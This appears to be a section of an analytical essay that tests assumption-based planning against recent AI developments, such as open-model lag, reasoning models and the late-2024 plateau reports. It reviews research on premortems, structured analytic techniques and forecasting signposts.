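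For some plans, though, the premise failed much later than January 2025. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think this changed in the summer of 2026 with GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, open models that can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth in revenue. If they are right, a government that started an 18-month cyber defence programme when R1 appeared would have finished at about the right time.

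Measurements of the lag in 2026 vary with the test. Open models have been about four months behind on the ECI since January, while Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index and finds that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, but by then the best closed model was well ahead of both. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives longer lags in some specialised areas, with six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for a visual test on assembling IKEA furniture.

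Even these figures may be too low, since developers can tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month lag closer to eight months.

The cost premise has therefore failed in part. More companies can now reproduce what the leaders did a few months ago, but closed models remain ahead. In the 2026 edition of its scenarios, GO-Science notes that a three-month lag still matters in a race between developers but is "almost nothing" for the spread of AI through society. An official who worries about criminals using last year's best model should treat the premise as failed, while one interested in who builds the first superhuman AI can still rely on it, with some caution.

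### The plateau reports of late 2024

Late in 2024, news reports claimed that scaling had hit a wall and that developers were getting less improvement from larger models than they had hoped. People had made similar claims before. Aschenbrenner writes in Situational Awareness that the quiet year after GPT-4's release led some to claim stagnation.

ECI scores show why the reports were believable. The first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126, and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129, a gain of three points in 20 months that is well within the margin of error. But OpenAI's o3-mini, released ten weeks later, scores 142. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026.

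The plateau thus applied only to models that, like GPT-4o, don't reason at length before they answer. When the reports appeared, o1-preview, which does, was already available. A signpost that tracked the best models of any kind would have avoided the false alarm raised by one that tracked only successors to GPT-4.

Even the narrower claim that larger pre-training runs had stopped helping was probably wrong. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow tested it with eight Llama 3 models of different sizes that Meta released within eight months. Meta's methods can't have improved much in that time, so the differences between the models show roughly what additional compute achieves. Judged against those differences, GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 at least as much as its tenfold increase in pre-training compute would suggest.

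GPT-4.5 was still a disappointment, because reasoning gave developers larger gains for less money. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he thought OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

Whether the alarm of late 2024 was false therefore depends on how a planner had worded the premise. It was correct for "The best models will come from ever-larger training runs," which was about to fail, but false for "The best models will keep improving." A planner who had written "Scaling will continue" could have read the same reports either way. The AI 2027 team's paradigm premise avoids this ambiguity because it includes reinforcement learning as well as language models.

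ABP's requirement that signposts be clear and genuine would have helped here, because the reports were partly about models that outsiders couldn't yet test. An alarm set for three disappointing models in a row from different companies might have gone off if the planner counted press reports, but probably not if the planner counted only released models. Waiting one more quarter would also have helped, because o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were out by the end of February 2025.

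### What hindsight does to the test

The results make ABP look better than it would have been in practice, because someone who knows what happened also knows which warnings to look up. GO-Science's first edition mentions many other things that could have gone wrong for AI developers, including a shortage of good text as early as 2026, the end of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), and lawsuits over copyright. Drafting began with a list of 27 uncertainties. If a planner had set one signpost for each, and each had a 10 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year, there would have been two or three false alarms a year on average. The planner would have had to notice the release of o1 among them.

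Hindsight also affects the wording and the thresholds. It is easy to say now that planners should have watched for models that think for longer. R1 used 12 percent of the leader's compute, so a threshold of 15 percent would have caught it and one of 10 percent would have missed it, but a planner in 2024 had no basis for choosing between them.

Some of the instruments are also new. The ECI puts many tests on a single scale, using a method that Ho and colleagues published only in 2025, so nobody could have set an ECI threshold before o1 came out. A planner in 2024 would have had to use individual tests, which quickly became too easy for the best models.

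The choice of cases is another problem. The reasoning shift and DeepSeek are famous because they surprised people. Two failures and one false alarm are also far too few to calculate error rates. A proper test would take every technical premise in a set of old scenarios, including the many that held, and count how often each signpost was right.

The signposts should come from someone who doesn't know the outcome, but most people who understand AI remember DeepSeek. Researchers could give the old scenarios to a language model trained before September 2024, such as Llama 3, and ask it to carry out the first three steps. It might plan poorly, but its answers would be free of hindsight. Alternatively, researchers can publish signposts for today's scenarios and grade them in two years.

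### Failures that no list would have contained

The hardest objection to ABP is that planners can't list possibilities nobody has thought of. These three cases don't test that objection, because somebody had described each possibility in print before it happened.

Step 2 partly answers this objection, because negating a premise takes no imagination. A planner in 2020 could have written "Something other than larger training runs will produce the best models" without knowing what that something would be. The planner would have been unlikely to guess that it would involve getting models to write out their reasoning step by step, which became common only around 2022.

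But an entry like this has no signpost, because the planner doesn't know what to look for, so it counts as a failure without warning in the warning-time tree. The planner can only start preparing now or choose measures that still help after the failure, such as keeping some money and staff uncommitted.

Asking experts doesn't reliably fill the gap, especially when change is faster than expected. Situational Awareness gives the example of MATH, a set of competition problems released in 2021, when the best models solved about 5 percent. The researchers who released it thought that relying on larger models alone would be impractical and that progress would probably require new algorithms. In August 2021, professional forecasters predicted the best score for June 2022, and the actual score, about 50 percent, was far above the top of their range. A survey like the Army's would probably not have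 produced "AI becomes good at mathematics within a year" as an element of change.

Lists of premises also tend to leave out the links between them. The experts who worked on GO-Science's first edition thought slow progress fitted best with open access, because open-source developers would catch up if the big laboratories ran out of breakthroughs. But the gap between open-source developers and the big laboratories narrowed while progress was fast. The first edition still covered the combination of fast progress and open access, because one of its five scenarios, Unpredictable Advanced AI, had the highest score for both capability and access.

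GO-Science's 2026 edition acknowledges that the gap has shortened despite rapid progress. But it merges Unpredictable Advanced AI into a scenario where access is limited, and in the only scenario built around open models, AI progress slows. Officials therefore can't use the new set to test their policies against a world where AI is both at its most capable and widely open.

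## Is there evidence that surfacing assumptions improves judgement?

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of ABP with another way of planning. Researchers have tested several related exercises, though, most often one in which people imagine that a plan has failed. These exercises usually make people less confident and help them think of more problems. There is much less evidence that they improve people's judgements or decisions.

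### The test its inventors proposed

Dewar and colleagues wrote in 1993 that no short-term test can prove that a planning method works, and that watching one plan for years can't prove it either unless a competing plan is made alongside it. They suggested asking instead whether planners find the method useful, and by that measure they considered assumption-based planning a success. Army planners had used it for doctrine and personnel, and others were studying it for equipment and intelligence. It was too early to say whether it was useful outside the Army.

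Adoption is some evidence that ABP is useful, because planners would probably have dropped it otherwise. But it doesn't show that their plans turned out better. People may like a method because it is orderly or gives them something to present to their superiors. The Army's interest also wasn't fully independent, since RAND was helping it update its long-range planning regulation, which might include ABP.

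Dewar (2002) explains in a later chapter, *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool*, that he defined the method's role narrowly, partly to avoid overselling it. ABP deliberately leaves out the world in which no assumption breaks, even though planners might consider it the most likely, because he thinks including it would distract them from the uncertainties. A fair test would therefore compare plans revised using ABP with plans revised in some other way.

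Such a test would be expensive because the researchers would have to compare whole teams. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a moderate effect (half a standard deviation), they would need about 64 teams for each of the two methods, or about 640 people in teams of five. They would also need plans whose outcomes they knew but the teams didn't. Shorter exercises are much easier to test, and some resemble parts of ABP.

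| Exercise | What people do | Closest part of ABP | Main difference from ABP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premortem | Assume that a plan has failed and explain why | Step 5, replanning for a failure | They don't have to find the plan's assumptions first |
| Considering the opposite | Ask how they would judge something if the reverse were true | Step 2, negating a premise | It corrects a single judgement |
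| Key assumptions check | List the assumptions behind a judgement and weigh the evidence for each | Steps 1 and 2 | It usually tests an analysis, not a plan |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Compare several explanations with the same evidence | Step 2, but only loosely | It looks for the best explanation |
| Conditional tree | Find early events that would change a later forecast | Step 3, signposts | It uses probabilities from the start |

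### Imagining that a plan has failed

In a premortem, the leader tells a team that its project has failed spectacularly. Each member writes down reasons for the failure, and they then take turns reading one out until the team has recorded them all. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007. In *The premortem*, Collins calls the academic literature on the exercise thin.

Klein cited only one experiment, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington in 1989. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. Collins points out that Klein described the result as a 30 percent improvement in *correctly* identifying reasons, which is a much stronger claim. If the extra three reasons are far-fetched, listing 13 instead of 10 just gives a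 team more to check.

This finding is most relevant to step 5 of ABP, where planners treat a merely plausible failure as certain. It offers less support for step 1, because the participants were explaining an event they were given and didn't have to find the unstated assumptions in a text.

Later experiments measured confidence. In one, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during the H1N1 flu, each using one of five methods, including a premortem. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. After the students came up with solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

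*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) tested whether imagining success would have the same effect. In the study, 53 students evaluated a plan for responding to a possible security breach at their university. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task, a large effect of 0.81 standard deviations. In a second experiment, with 43 students, working in groups made no significant difference, but a sample that small could easily miss a real one.

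Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. If a plan has an 80 percent chance of success and the team's confidence falls from 80 to 60 percent, its judgement has got worse. Neither experiment had a true outcome to compare the ratings with. The same problem would arise with a technical premise. If a premortem in late 2024 had persuaded someone to doubt that the best models would keep improving, that person would have been wrong.

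An experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) comes closer to a real test because its scenario was based on a historical case. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Half the task was to recommend changes to the plan. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used.

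Collins reports that premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did, and suggested more effective changes. They were also better at finding the serious risks that people in the historical case had missed. This is the best evidence that imagining failure can reveal real dangers as well as produce longer lists. But 101 people make only 17 to 25 teams, so about ten used each technique. An experiment of that size can reliably detect only very large effects, and its estimates of the effects it does detect are often too high.

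In the thesis *Improving Planning*, Peabody (2017) tested the premortem in conditions closer to army planning. In one experiment, 52 Army cadets worked in teams on six field exercises with limited time, half with the premortem and half with a standard military method of evaluating plans. Peabody writes that the premortem can reduce overconfidence and help people think of more reasons why a plan might fail. The thesis comes from Veinott's university, and Veinott worked on both confidence studies, one of them with Klein. More results from researchers with no connection to the technique would be useful.

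Teams don't always act on the problems they find. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, through a year-long project. On average, each team found 17.8 reasons its game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent failure. Many of the reasons concerned complexity, such as too many levels, yet few teams made their games simpler. AI developers might similarly list a chip shortage as a risk and still promise investors a product that needs more chips than they can buy.

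People may also look for causes in the wrong place. In other experiments, people who imagined having failed at something tended to blame bad luck or circumstances rather than their own skill or effort. ABP could encourage this, because the Army analysts were mainly interested in assumptions about things the Army had little or no control over. An AI company that used the method the same way might list a war over Taiwan and overlook its own poor management.

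Organisations that use premortems tend to like them. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex. It reports that the premortems greatly improved the teams' ability to identify risks. This evidence from real projects is useful, but practitioners were judging their own practice, so it has the same weakness as the Army's adoption of ABP.

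### Arguing against one's own view

Telling people to be objective often does little. *Considering the opposite: a corrective strategy for social judgement* (Lord, Preston and Lepper, 1984) reports two experiments, with 150 participants, that tested a more specific instruction. In one, people with strong views on the death penalty read studies of whether it deters murder. Some were told to be as fair as possible. Others were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. The second instruction reduced bias more. It also worked better in the other experiment, where people tested their impressions of someone's personality.

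Anyone weighing evidence about a technical premise can do the same. A reader who believes that language models will automate AI research could imagine that METR's time horizon had stopped growing. If they would then dismiss METR's tasks as artificial, they should also count that objection against the growth METR found. A sceptic who dismisses the tasks should ask whether the same tasks would have seemed more convincing if the time horizon had stayed flat.

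The technique also helps with numerical estimates. An anchor is a number that pulls people's estimates towards it, even if they have little reason to trust it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts were less influenced by an anchor after they had listed arguments against it. The dates in AI 2027 could be anchors, so a planner who has read the scenario might list reasons why March 2027 is wrong before estimating when a superhuman coder will arrive.

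These experiments are better evidence for the negation in step 2 than the premortem studies are, because they measured a bias directly. But they concern immediate judgements, and it can take years to find out whether an AI forecast was right. Participants were also told which claim to question, while an analyst reading an AI scenario may first have to find it.

### What intelligence agencies learned

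After wrongly judging that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, American intelligence agencies trained many analysts in structured techniques, including the key assumptions check, but made little effort to find out whether the techniques worked. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), a RAND report, reviews the evidence and describes a pilot study of 63 intelligence documents.

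The key assumptions check is the technique most similar to ABP's first two steps. One CIA paper in the pilot was built around it. The analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement, then looked for evidence for and against each. They also noted missing information, considered what would follow if an assumption was wrong, and checked whether any had stopped being true. An appendix recorded dissenting views and rated how much the conclusion depended on each assumption.

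Artner and colleagues thought this made the paper better at looking ahead and let it cover several plausible outcomes. They expected the paper to be most useful to specialists developing strategies for those outcomes, and less useful to a senior official who wanted a single projection. In another document, from the National Intelligence Council, they found that the analysts had not tested a crucial assumption that was open to challenge.

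Of the 63 documents, 18 visibly used at least one structured technique. These generally covered a broader range of outcomes and implications than the other 45, many of which assumed that current trends would continue. That is partly true by definition, because a paper built on alternative scenarios has to discuss more than one outcome. The analysts also chose where to use the techniques, and may have picked subjects that were more open to begin with. Artner and colleagues did not test whether the predictions came true, and they say their sample is too small for general conclusions.

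Earlier experiments had mixed results. Structured hypothesis testing made analysts markedly more accurate in one experiment, published by the Joint Military Intelligence College in 2000, but had little effect in a second. The Mitre Corporation found in 2004 that analysis of competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes), but only in people without a professional intelligence background. Academic studies found that assigning a devil's advocate to argue against a group's view sometimes left the group more confident in that view.

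David Mandel and colleagues later tested analysis of competing hypotheses on trained intelligence analysts in an experiment published in 2018. Analysts who learned and used the technique were slightly less accurate than those who used no particular method. In contrast, adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging them across analysts, reduced the average error by 61 percent.

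This result doesn't count heavily against ABP, because analysis of competing hypotheses is too different a method. But that method was also sensible, and experts recommended it for years, so the result is a good reason not to assume that ABP works because its steps make sense. The result also suggests an easy addition to step 2, in which several people separately estimate how likely a premise is to fail and the planners average their answers.

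### How much would a signpost change a forecast?

The most relevant evidence on AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions. For a study published in 2024, it brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The median estimate was 20 percent among the concerned group, all experts in the field, and 0.12 percent among the sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records on other questions.

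The institute asked them to work together to find the questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. This is close to looking for signposts, since each question had to connect something observable soon with a belief about the distant future. One of the best questions was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

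The discussions barely changed either group's forecast. The researchers calculated that learning the answer to one of the best questions would, on average, close about 5 percent of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

A small average effect can include a rare large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance of an answer that would halve a 20-point gap, and that any other answer would leave the gap unchanged. The expected reduction is only one point, but the rare answer would reduce the gap by ten. A planner should therefore ask both how far a signpost would change the forecast and how likely it is to appear.

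The groups were much closer when asked about a longer period and a broader range of outcomes. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group a 40 percent chance, that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years, including a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement may have been about how soon and how completely things could go wrong. Identifying such a disagreement is useful even if nobody changes their mind, because planners can then look for evidence about speed instead of arguing about danger in general.

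In a second study from 2024, the institute tried a more systematic way of choosing questions. It interviewed 21 AI experts and three top forecasters to build conditional trees, in which each question assumes a particular answer to the one before. For example, the first question might be whether AI will automate most AI research by 2030, and the second whether governments will restrict it if that happens. The interviews produced 75 questions.

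Eight top forecasters estimated how much the answer to each question would change their forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100. The trees' questions that resolve in 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as the popular AI questions that the institute took from two forecasting websites for comparison. This supports the idea behind step 3, that people find better warning signs by working back from what would change their minds than by watching whatever attracts attention.

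The study measured how much forecasters expected to change their minds, and people may react differently when an event happens. The panel was also small, with eight forecasters, and nine times a very small amount of information can still be little information. Neither study shows that its participants became more accurate.

### What could happen and what probably will

In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warn that imagined futures can distort AI policy. They distinguish probabilistic thinking, which estimates how likely outcomes are, from possibilistic thinking, which explores the effects of events whether or not anyone can say how likely they are. They consider both useful, but they worry that people who set probabilities aside when writing a scenario often treat it as likely afterwards.

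One reason is that detail makes a story more convincing. A world where China catches up because a small company finds a cheap training method can't be more likely than one where China catches up for any reason, but it may seem so to readers who can picture the company. Frightening stories also tend to make people ignore probability altogether. Montgomery and Nelson give the example of the "one percent doctrine", under which American officials treated a 1 percent chance of a threat as a certainty. They connect this doctrine with the country's fixation on Iraqi weapons.

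In another example, 90 percent of RAND's own nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for such attacks encouraged governments to keep weapons ready for immediate launch, which made accidental war more likely.

Experiments give this concern some support. In a 2005 book, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert prediction, described two experiments in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Artner and colleagues mention the usual reply, that intelligence agencies write scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict which one will occur.

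Defenders of ABP can reply in the same way, since in step 2 planners consider only what could happen. The reply is right about the method's purpose but doesn't settle how the method affects people. Dewar and colleagues strongly recommend writing a fictional world for each failed assumption because such worlds are evocative and get others interested in responding. Those qualities can also make an unlikely world seem likely.

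Relying on probabilities can also be dangerous. Montgomery and Nelson note that American agencies did not act on warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, because they thought such a plot highly unlikely. They also quote the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once said there was a 90 percent chance that human-level AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025. He later called the statement "complete gibberish" and wondered where he had got the numbers.

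Their remedy is for scenario writers to change as little about the future as possible and avoid heroic assumptions, including machine-learning methods that don't yet exist. This would keep many stories realistic, but it is too strict for testing a paradigm premise. In 2020 nobody had trained large language models by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, so the rule would have excluded the change that overturned the premise about ever-larger training runs. Planners can keep the other half of the rule, which is to be realistic about how fast organisations adopt technology.

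### Can planners do without probabilities?

Planners can list plausible failures without assigning them numerical probabilities. Deciding that an event is "plausible" already involves a rough judgement of probability, but it doesn't require choosing between 5 and 15 percent. Avoiding numbers at this stage also makes it harder to round unlikely events down to zero.

Planners can often decide when to start a hedge without probabilities too. As with the 18-month cyber defence programme, they need only the earliest date the assumption could plausibly fail and the time the hedge takes. However, people may disagree as much about that date as about a probability.

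Whether a hedge is worth paying for depends on probability, but a rough estimate may be enough. Suppose a cyber defence programme costs $100 million and would prevent $2 billion of damage if the cost premise failed. The programme pays for itself if the chance of failure is above 5 percent. Officials who put the chance at 20 percent and those who put it at 60 can both support the programme, and they need to investigate further only if some of them think the chance could be below 5 percent.

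To choose between two hedges, planners have to compare how likely the two failures are. If a second programme costs the same but would prevent only $1 billion of damage, the first is better unless the failure it guards against is less than half as likely as the other. Planners who can't judge whether it is have no good reason to prefer either programme, unless one would also be useful for something else.

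Signposts depend most on probability. In the earlier example, one alarm raised the probability of failure from 20 to 64 percent. If the starting probability is 2 percent, the same alarm raises it to 12.5 percent. A planner who refuses to give a starting probability can still choose what to watch, but can't say whether an alarm is a reason to change the plan.

Planners should therefore write down rough ranges before anyone reads the fictional worlds, so that a vivid story doesn't influence the estimates. If someone wants to raise a number after reading a story, the others can ask what new evidence the story contained.
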